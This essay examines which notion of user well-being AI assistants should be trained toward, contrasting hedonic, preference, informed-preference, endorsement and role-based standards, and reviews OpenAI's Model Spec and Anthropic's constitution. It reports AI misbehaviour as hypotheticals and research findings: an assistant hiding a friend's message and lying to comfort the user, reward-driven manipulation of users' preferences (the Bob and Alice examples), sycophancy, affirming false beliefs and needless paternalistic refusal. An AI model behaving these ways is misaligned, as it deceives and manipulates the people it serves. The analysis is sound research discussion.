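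An assistant that manages a user's messages could raise the same problem as Nozick's experience machine. To spare her feelings, it might hide the message in which her friend ends the friendship, and tell her that he has forgiven her and is travelling. If she feels better that night, remembers the assistant fondly and never finds out, her experiencing self and her remembering self would both give it the highest rating.

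*Objective list* theories can explain what went wrong. On these theories, certain things, such as friendship, knowledge and health, are good for people whether or not they enjoy them. Mitrouchev considers the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which focuses on what people are able to do and be, a promising version. Nussbaum's list has ten capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation, play and control over one's environment. These are opportunities, so a person can have them and decide not to use them.

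*AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives the standard objection that such a theory could count something as good for a person even if it does not appeal to her. For example, an assistant using the theory might keep urging a contented hermit to join a choir without any evidence that the theory fits him.

*Desire satisfaction* theories avoid this by defining well-being as getting what one wants. *AI Wellbeing* quotes two philosophers who describe this as the dominant view among economists and philosophers. Such theories can also explain the harm in the hidden message, because the user wanted her friend back and did not get him, whatever she believed. But the philosopher Chris Heathwood argues that only desires involving genuine attraction contribute to well-being, and that a mere disposition to act does not. The cocaine users who kept pressing a button for a dose they could not feel had the disposition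 without any apparent attraction.

People also want things because they have the facts wrong. The natural solution is to satisfy *informed preferences*, meaning what the person would want if she knew the relevant facts and had thought about them. This position is strong because it lets an assistant tell the user that her friend's silence has an innocent explanation, without requiring anyone to decide for her that friendship is good. In practice, though, nobody can observe what a better-informed version of the user would want, so somebody has to estimate it, and the estimate can easily become what the developer thinks she should want.

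In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) try to keep a broad idea of flourishing without imposing it. It covers health, meaning, character and close relationships as well as satisfaction. They distinguish between guidance a user authorises to help her act on her own higher goals and goals that someone else sets for her. Another user may prefer a system that simply follows instructions. This distinction answers the hermit's complaint, but it helps less when a user has formed her higher goals over a year of talking to the same assistant.

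### Relying on choices without a theory of happiness

Some economists would rather not decide what well-being is. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who criticised objective happiness in 2010, argued that happiness is too ambiguous to replace preferences in welfare economics. He treats preferences as evidence of what benefits people, and doesn't think that satisfying them is good in itself. They count as evidence only if people are well informed, judge competently and are choosing for their own benefit. These conditions are useful for sorting the signals an assistant gets from its users. They probably hold when a user picks the shorter of two summaries of her own notes, but they don't hold when a user is furious with a friend or can't tell whether a medical answer is right.

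Mitrouchev gives another reason to go back to choices. If people choose according to their memories, and memories are what matter to them, then their choices show what is good for them. He also cites a study in which British households' choices mostly agreed with their reported well-being. The argument works best for experiences that people repeat and remember, such as holidays, and works badly for the student with the finished essay, who has no memory of the skill he failed to acquire.

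In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule that relies mainly on people's choices but allows those choices to be inconsistent. Roughly, option x is better for a person than option y if he never chooses y when both are available, whatever the circumstances. Declining the finished essay is therefore better for a student who declines it both a day ahead and on the day. For the more present-biased student, who changes his mind on the day, the rule doesn't rank the two options unless there is evidence that he misunderstood them on one of the two occasions. If the assistant had told him that practice makes no difference to exam results, an economist could discard the choice he made on that advice.

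This rule is appealing because it never overrules a person who chooses consistently. But it gives no answer in most of the cases that make it difficult to choose a training target. A persuasive assistant can also undo the judgments the rule does make. If the assistant talks the first student into accepting an essay even once, the rule no longer supports a judgment against the essay unless the economist finds a reason to discard that choice. Finding one requires some theory of mistakes, which the rule was meant to keep to a minimum.

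Robert Sugden, Kahneman's co-author on the stock of memories, goes further and rejects the search for true preferences. He and his colleagues argue that economists who correct for bias assume there is a perfectly rational agent trapped inside each person's faulty psychology, without any psychological grounds for thinking one exists. Sugden proposes judging arrangements by how much opportunity they give people to get whatever they turn out to want and are willing to pay for. If the user wants the furious message at night and a gentle one in the morning, both wishes are hers. An assistant that followed Sugden's approach would write either message when she asked for it, without treating the morning's wish as the real one.

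That is a serious defence of doing what users ask, because it treats them as responsible adults and keeps companies from diagnosing their customers' preferences. But opportunities at different times compete. In the screen-time experiment, most people who could set limits on their apps still had effective ones after three months. The option to set a limit is an opportunity, but the limit works by removing a later one. Similarly, the essay gives the student more options tonight and fewer next month. An assistant also does more than offer options, since what it tells the user can change which ones she wants.

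### Endorsement on reflection

Many people would say that an assistant should do what its user would endorse on reflection. This is attractive because it leaves the final judgment to the user. It is hard to apply, partly because her judgment can keep changing. A user who sends an angry message may regret it the next morning, feel worse when the hurt reply comes, and a year later be glad she sent it because the quarrel eased the tension. Her later judgments draw on more information, but they are also affected by forgetting and luck.

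Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, consider treating a person as a series of time-slices and combining their preferences. This requires deciding how much weight to give past, present and future slices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that it ignores the unity that makes someone a person rather than a collection of moments of consciousness. The same objection applies to taking the two selves too literally, since a woman who sends a message and later regrets it is one person, who still has to apologise for it.

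The difficulty grows if the assistant helped to produce the later view. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, has learned that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and sincerely approves, though she might have been horrified by this when she made the request.

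In another of their examples, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates this at first and scores it −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores it +100. If the assistant's reward is the sum of his scores, each given at the time, three rounds bring in

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

and with three or more rounds, the best policy is to convert him. This sum is close to total utility, so an assistant that serves the experiencing self has an incentive to change the user into someone who is easier to please. The axioms rank profiles of feeling and place no limits on how an assistant may bring them about.

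Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences protects him here, but it fails if he already believes in conspiracy theories when he starts using the assistant. The assistant would then keep showing them to him, even if he would otherwise have stopped believing them. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Their other example is a therapy chatbot that encourages a patient's unhealthy patterns of thought because he endorsed them at the start.

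The paper compares eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. All of them either reward undesirable influence or are so cautious that in many situations the assistant can do nothing. The paper also finds that scores alone don't determine which influence is acceptable. Bob's scores for conspiracy theories could be the same as his scores for physiotherapy exercises that he hated at first and later valued, but most people would want the assistant to persist with the exercises. The two cases differ in how the content changes him and whether it is true or useful, which his scores don't record.

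A case adapted from Derek Parfit has no stable answer. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he doesn't expect it to make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike being a poet, so he would endorse whichever life he wasn't leading.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, add that asking people what they endorse can change the answer. People form many preferences on the spot, and the wording of a question affects the result. After making a choice, they also tend to value the chosen option more, especially if their preference was weak to begin with. A year of daily use involves many such choices. Kanwal and Tran also divide preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals to identity and values. At the moment of sending, the user may want relief, have the goal of getting an apology, think of herself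 as a loyal friend and value honesty. What she would endorse depends on which of these layers she consults.

Their remedy is to govern how an assistant influences people's preferences over time, so that people endorse the changes, and the changes rest on accurate beliefs and don't come from manipulation. They are right that influence isn't wrong in itself, since schools teach fairness and health services try to make people want to stop smoking. Still, the remedy gives a developer a say in how its users' values develop, and it again uses endorsement as one of the tests.

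A lack of regret doesn't show that a habit is good for someone, either. Kahneman and colleagues suspected that some addicts don't regret their addiction because they neglect duration. Ten minutes at +8 followed by ten hours at −1 total −520 when summed by the minute, yet the average of the peak and the end is +3.5. An addict who remembers his day this way could reflect sincerely and still endorse a habit that makes most of it worse.

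False beliefs are harder still, because a better record of past feelings would not expose them. Conversations in which Claude's users had adopted false beliefs got unusually good ratings, and a user who wrongly believes that her relatives are spying on her may stay grateful to the assistant for the rest of her life. The informed-preference theory handles this case correctly, since she would withdraw her thanks if she knew the truth. But applying the theory requires an independent check of the facts, which is possible for a claim about spying relatives but much less so for a judgment that someone's partner is "toxic".

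A hedonist can defend a comforting falsehood that nobody will ever discover. For example, a widow might ask whether her husband suffered, when a false "no" would give her twenty easier years. I think many would agree that the best reply to the hedonist is that she asked because she wanted to know.

A falsehood leaves that wish unmet even if she never finds out. An assistant could respect both the wish and her grief by asking how much she wants to hear.

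### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant, however carefully a developer selects them. They propose training it to meet the standards of its role, as people expect a good human assistant to do. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what the user wants. When her options are hard to compare, it helps her understand them and leaves the choice to her. It puts her lasting values ahead of a passing request that conflicts with them, and lets those values change without steering them. It also takes other people into account. In the example they give, a user wishes someone harm out of anger. The assistant might try to dissuade her, and might refuse if she asked it to harm the person directly.

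In the quarrel, the assistant can apply this standard without first deciding which self is the real one. Before the user sends the message, the assistant can point out that it is likely to hurt her friend and offer a milder version. If she still wants to send the angry one, and it is only rude, the decision is hers. If she comes back in the morning regretting it, the assistant shouldn't pretend the message was fine to end the chat pleasantly.

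The proposal also changes how to read existing training data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that paid raters usually judge whether an answer is good of its kind, for instance whether it follows the instructions or is harmless, rather than report what they want for themselves. A reward model trained on those judgments is already learning a standard for the assistant's role, although developers often describe it as learning human preferences.

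The main objection is that phrases such as "acceptable" influence and "good" assistance leave open the questions that theories of well-being were trying to answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that they have no definitive list of standards and want the people affected to negotiate one. Those people will disagree, as friends do about when to interfere. Still, Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that assistants can help in acceptable ways without a theory of what a changing person really wants, because people already manage to. But a friend who gives bad advice usually hears about it and can do better next time, whereas judging an assistant only on whether its answers fit the role would never reveal that the role's standards were wrong. Developers would still have to find out what happened to the people it advised.

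## What developers say they aim for and what researchers propose

The Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its own models, now includes a case very like the quarrel. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the spec around five values, which it introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's observation that "on reflection a user might regret sending an angry email". The model can point this out and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually want as a decision they have already made.

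In this passage, OpenAI rejects two simpler aims. A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" would give the user the draft she likes and do nothing more. One that privately decides what she "really" wants might refuse to write it. OpenAI's position is close to the informed-preference theory, except that the model only advises the user on what she would prefer if she were better informed, and then follows her actual choice.

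### The aims in the documents

OpenAI's August 2025 statement about ChatGPT is harder to classify because it contains several aims. OpenAI says it cares less about clicks or time spent than about whether users leave "having done what you came for", which is an outcome measured against the user's own goal. The company also looks at whether people return and hopes they will subscribe, both of which are choices. It argues that these aims align because people whom ChatGPT helps will want more of it and pay for it. Even if that is true, people may also subscribe because they have grown attached to a chatbot or can no longer do the work without it.

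The statement ends with a test of whether OpenAI's staff would feel reassured "if someone we love turned to ChatGPT for support". This matches none of the four utilities, because it relies on the judgment of a third person who cares about the user. It would catch some failures that ratings miss. For example, few people would be reassured to learn that an assistant had kept their sister from seeing a friend's farewell message, even if she was content. But the test doesn't produce a score that developers could train on.

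Laukkonen and colleagues describe the constitution that Anthropic issued for Claude in January 2026 as relying more on ethical reasoning than on prohibitions. Anthropic asks Claude to consider people's long-term interests, and accepts their reliance on Claude if they would endorse it on reflection. This is a form of reflective endorsement, and it shares that theory's difficulties when the assistant has helped shape the reflection.

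| Stated aim | Source | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| Users leave having done what they came for | OpenAI, August 2025 | An outcome, by the user's own standard |
| Users return and subscribe | OpenAI, August 2025 | Decision utility |
| Staff would be reassured if a loved one used it | OpenAI, August 2025 | A third person's judgment |
| Users can weigh what they might later regret | Model Spec, quoted by Mowshowitz | Informed preference, as advice |
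| Reliance is of a kind the person would endorse | Anthropic's constitution | Reflective endorsement |
| More new users are active after 30 days | Chai's 2023 experiments | Decision utility |

OpenAI and Anthropic both write mainly about what people are trying to do and would approve of, and much less about how pleasant people's experiences are. None of these aims is total utility or remembered utility.

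A document can also favour one of a person's conflicting wishes without mentioning utility. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by who gives them, placing those of a company that builds on the model above those of its users. When two instructions from the same level conflict, the later one wins. Suppose the student tells his assistant in the morning not to write his essay, then asks for the essay that night. Read literally, the rule means the model should write it. If a tutoring company had told the model to offer only hints, he wouldn't get the essay, and the Spec includes an example of a pupil who tries to cancel such an instruction and fails. Under the 2025 rules, the student therefore had no reliable way to make his morning instruction hold, although a company could impose a similar limit on him.

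The 2026 revision may soften this. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it adds guidance on how the model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what a person wants. An assistant that follows this guidance could at least remind the student of what he said that morning.

### Promises and evidence of training

Training may not produce the behaviour a developer says it aims for. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons. The company usually writes the Spec for models up to three months ahead of its present ones. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach the opposite, and it can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. When the October revision came out, OpenAI said that its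 current models did not fully reflect it and that it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

OpenAI tests its models on scenarios chosen to cover as many of the Model Spec's rules as possible, and reports that newer models comply better. It attributes a small part of the improvement to judging older models by rules that were written later. These tests are evidence that the Model Spec affects what models write. But they grade only the replies, so a model could pass all of them and leave its users no better off.

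The commitment about engagement is harder to check. The 2025 Spec barred the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI. In its example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the model should say that the free plan may be enough. By March 2026, OpenAI described the commitment as optimising for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Whether OpenAI meets it depends on who decides which time is beneficial, and nobody can determine that from a log of hours. An outsider also couldn't tell from the model's replies whether OpenAI had chosen between two versions by how often users returned.

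By contrast, researchers at Meta and Chai published what they had rewarded, including, in Meta's case, the weight on predicted hearts. Readers can therefore see what those experiments trained for, whatever the companies' stated aims. The most useful disclosure would include the aim, the signals used to pursue it, and the results of a long trial that did not rely on the model's or the company's assessment of itself.

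### A mode trained for well-being

Anderson and colleagues want developers to offer at least one widely accessible mode that they train and evaluate for long-term well-being. Users would switch it on themselves and pick a role for the assistant. In the quarrel, a *concierge* would write the message. A *collaborator* would think it through with her, perhaps by asking what she hopes her friend will do when he reads it. A *coach* would challenge her, give a brief reason tied to something she has said she wants, and let her overrule it.

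The roles are meant to replace an assistant's choice between complying and refusing, and they could change during a conversation. Anderson and colleagues cite press reports of users who developed delusions over days or weeks and mentioned lost sleep or mounting stress while the chatbot kept acting as an enthusiastic partner. In a well-being mode, the assistant would watch for such patterns, slow the conversation down, and ask whether the user wanted a different role before suggesting outside help.

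Their least demanding proposal for training is to score single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being. In one example, a user keeps asking whether someone's ambiguous messages mean romantic interest. Answering "They're probably just busy" once is harmless, but repeating it for weeks can keep her from facing the question, and no rating of a single reply would penalise that. A reward could instead favour replies that help her tolerate not knowing, invite her to consider the other person's view, or comfort her without endorsing her interpretation. Researchers would still have to show that such replies lead to better results. The more demanding proposals, predicting how a conversation will turn out and comparing whole conversations, have the weaknesses already described for late signals.

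The choice of role can also depend on when the user makes it. At eleven at night, the angry user will probably pick the concierge, and even if she picked the coach a month earlier, she can still switch. One remedy would be to let her decide in advance that any change of role takes effect the next morning, much as the limits in the screen-time experiment took effect the next day. This delay would protect her plan but would take away some of the immediate control that Anderson and colleagues promise her.

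### Four objections to the mode

Some people think general preference training is the right default because it produces assistants that most people find easy to use, while an assistant that pursued their long-term good might feel intrusive. Anderson and colleagues answer that they would leave the default alone and make the long-term mode optional. This meets the objection but limits how much harm the proposal can prevent. If a tenth of users switch the mode on and it halves the harm they would otherwise suffer, total harm falls by 5%, assuming that everyone is equally at risk. It falls by less if those who most enjoy flattery are the least likely to switch the mode on. An optional mode is a good way to find out what works, but it does little to protect people who don't know they need it.

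The second objection is that measuring long-term outcomes is too noisy and too intrusive. Anderson and colleagues reply that developers already optimise for engagement, which also affects people's lives and which nobody audits. They ask for voluntary follow-ups that collect as little data as possible. Their reply is convincing for evaluation, because a developer comparing two versions of an assistant needs only each person's answer and a label for the version they used. Detecting a small difference would take 12,600 answers, so if one person in twenty agreed to reply, the developer would have to invite about 252,000 people.

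Training needs more data, because the developer has to link a user's later answers to what she wrote in order to reward particular replies. If she wrote about a quarrel with a friend, that includes what she said about the friend, who did not consent. The proposal to monitor users for distress, lost sleep and growing dependence is more intrusive still, because the system would have to draw conclusions about a person's health from weeks of conversation. The user's consent makes this more acceptable, but it is still hard to call the data collection minimal.

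Anderson and colleagues respond to the concern about paternalism with choice, reversibility and stated reasons, but concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. Their response works well when the coach disagrees openly, since the user can read the objection and reject it. It works less well for the reward used to train the coach. A developer who rewards replies for helping people live with ambiguity has taken a view of how to live. A user who would be better off demanding a straight answer from the man she is seeing may never learn that training tilted the advice towards tolerating ambiguity. Publishing what the mode rewards would help, though few users would read it.

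OpenAI's documents show concern about the opposite mistake, paternalism. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model fails by asking for an ethical justification before it will help. The 2025 Spec made as many rules as possible easy to override, and avoiding paternalism was the stated reason. Laukkonen and colleagues raise questions that neither approach answers, including who has the standing to define flourishing and who is accountable if a system built to promote it fails some groups of people.

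The last objection is that companies can solve the problem through product design, without retraining. For example, OpenAI reminds users to take a break during long sessions. The button for stopping reads "This was helpful", so clicks on it measure departures, not praise. Anderson and colleagues expect a model trained for approval to keep working against such features. Two earlier findings support them: warnings about sycophancy did not reduce its influence, and written instructions often failed to keep a chatbot's manner stable. But the Turkish students who received hints avoided the loss on the exam, and the researchers got those hints by instructing GPT-4, without training it. Nobody has yet directly compared the same advice mode built by instruction and by training. Until someone does, companies have good reason to start with design, which is cheaper and easier to reverse.

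### Two broader programmes

Denton and colleagues, who are researchers at Google, named "alignment myopia" in a paper that doesn't commit the company to anything. They divide well-being into thinking skills, social health, emotional life, and identity and agency. In each area, they find that the benefit comes early enough to show up in a rating, while the possible harm builds up with repetition. A person who rehearses a difficult conversation with an assistant may go into the real one with more confidence, but if she consults it before every such conversation, she may stop trusting her own judgment. Some of the harms they discuss would not appear in any individual's record. For example, people who get answers on demand may add less to the shared knowledge that others, and future models, learn from.

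The most useful evidence Denton and colleagues offer developers is the history of recommendation systems. When platforms moved from clicks to "long-term value", they usually measured it by whether people kept coming back. According to the paper, this often failed to reduce problems such as addiction, and sometimes made them worse. The warning applies directly to OpenAI's attention to daily, weekly and monthly returns, because even a measure taken over months may record only decision utility.

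Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that safety training teaches a model what to avoid but leaves open a wide range of behaviour that is merely harmless. They compare a good assistant to a doctor, who promotes health as well as treating disease but leaves the final choice to the patient. They suggest changes at every stage of development, from adding more examples of wise and considerate conversation to the training text to building memory systems that put a user's long-term projects ahead of impulsive requests. The last idea is hard to reconcile with the Model Spec's warning about deciding for people, since the system would have to classify some of the user's requests as impulsive.

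They also propose short-term signs of later flourishing, such as a growing sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others. A sense of competence is a doubtful sign, given that students in the Turkish trial did not notice how little they had learned. A better candidate is what they call *scaffolded success*, in which the assistant helps someone complete a task and also builds the skill to do it alone. A developer could turn this into a reward:

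reward = (1 − w) × task result + w × later result without help

Here w is the weight on skill. Suppose writing the student's essay for him scores 1 on the task and 0.4 on a later unaided test, while giving him hints scores 0.8 and 0.7. Hints then earn the higher reward when w is above 0.4. The trainee chef who only wants to finish his algebra worksheet could set w to zero, which is roughly equivalent to choosing a concierge.

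All three papers treat immediate preference as an unreliable guide to lasting benefit, and recommend that developers balance several objectives and avoid imposing one idea of a good life. Their proposals differ in how much an engineer could build from them. Denton and colleagues call for new objectives without specifying one. Laukkonen and colleagues offer many directions, of which scaffolded success is the closest to a usable reward. Anderson and colleagues go furthest, ordering signals by cost and proposing a product that would use them. None of the papers reports training a model this way, so the case for their remedies is much weaker than the case that there is a problem.

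### Where immediate approval is good enough

Anderson and colleagues would keep immediate preference as the target for coding, summarising, finding information and many other productivity tasks. This makes sense because users can quickly judge the results. If a user asks for a script that renames her holiday photographs, she can run it and judge that particular reply within a minute. Developers can train on her judgement without a follow-up survey or a theory of what makes a good life. She would also be annoyed if the assistant acted as a coach and asked whether she ought to learn to write the script herself.

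The subject of a request only roughly indicates whether this holds. A program can run today and expose its users' data next year. Someone who asks for a summary because she hasn't read the report can't tell what the summary left out. In such cases the developer needs a test, an expert or a later check as well as the user's approval. It also matters whether the user wants anything from the task besides success.

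Dividing requests by subject would misclassify the request for the angry message. It looks like a writing task, and the draft did everything the user asked. She would have had no reason to switch on a well-being mode before asking, so only the ordinary assistant could have suggested waiting until morning.
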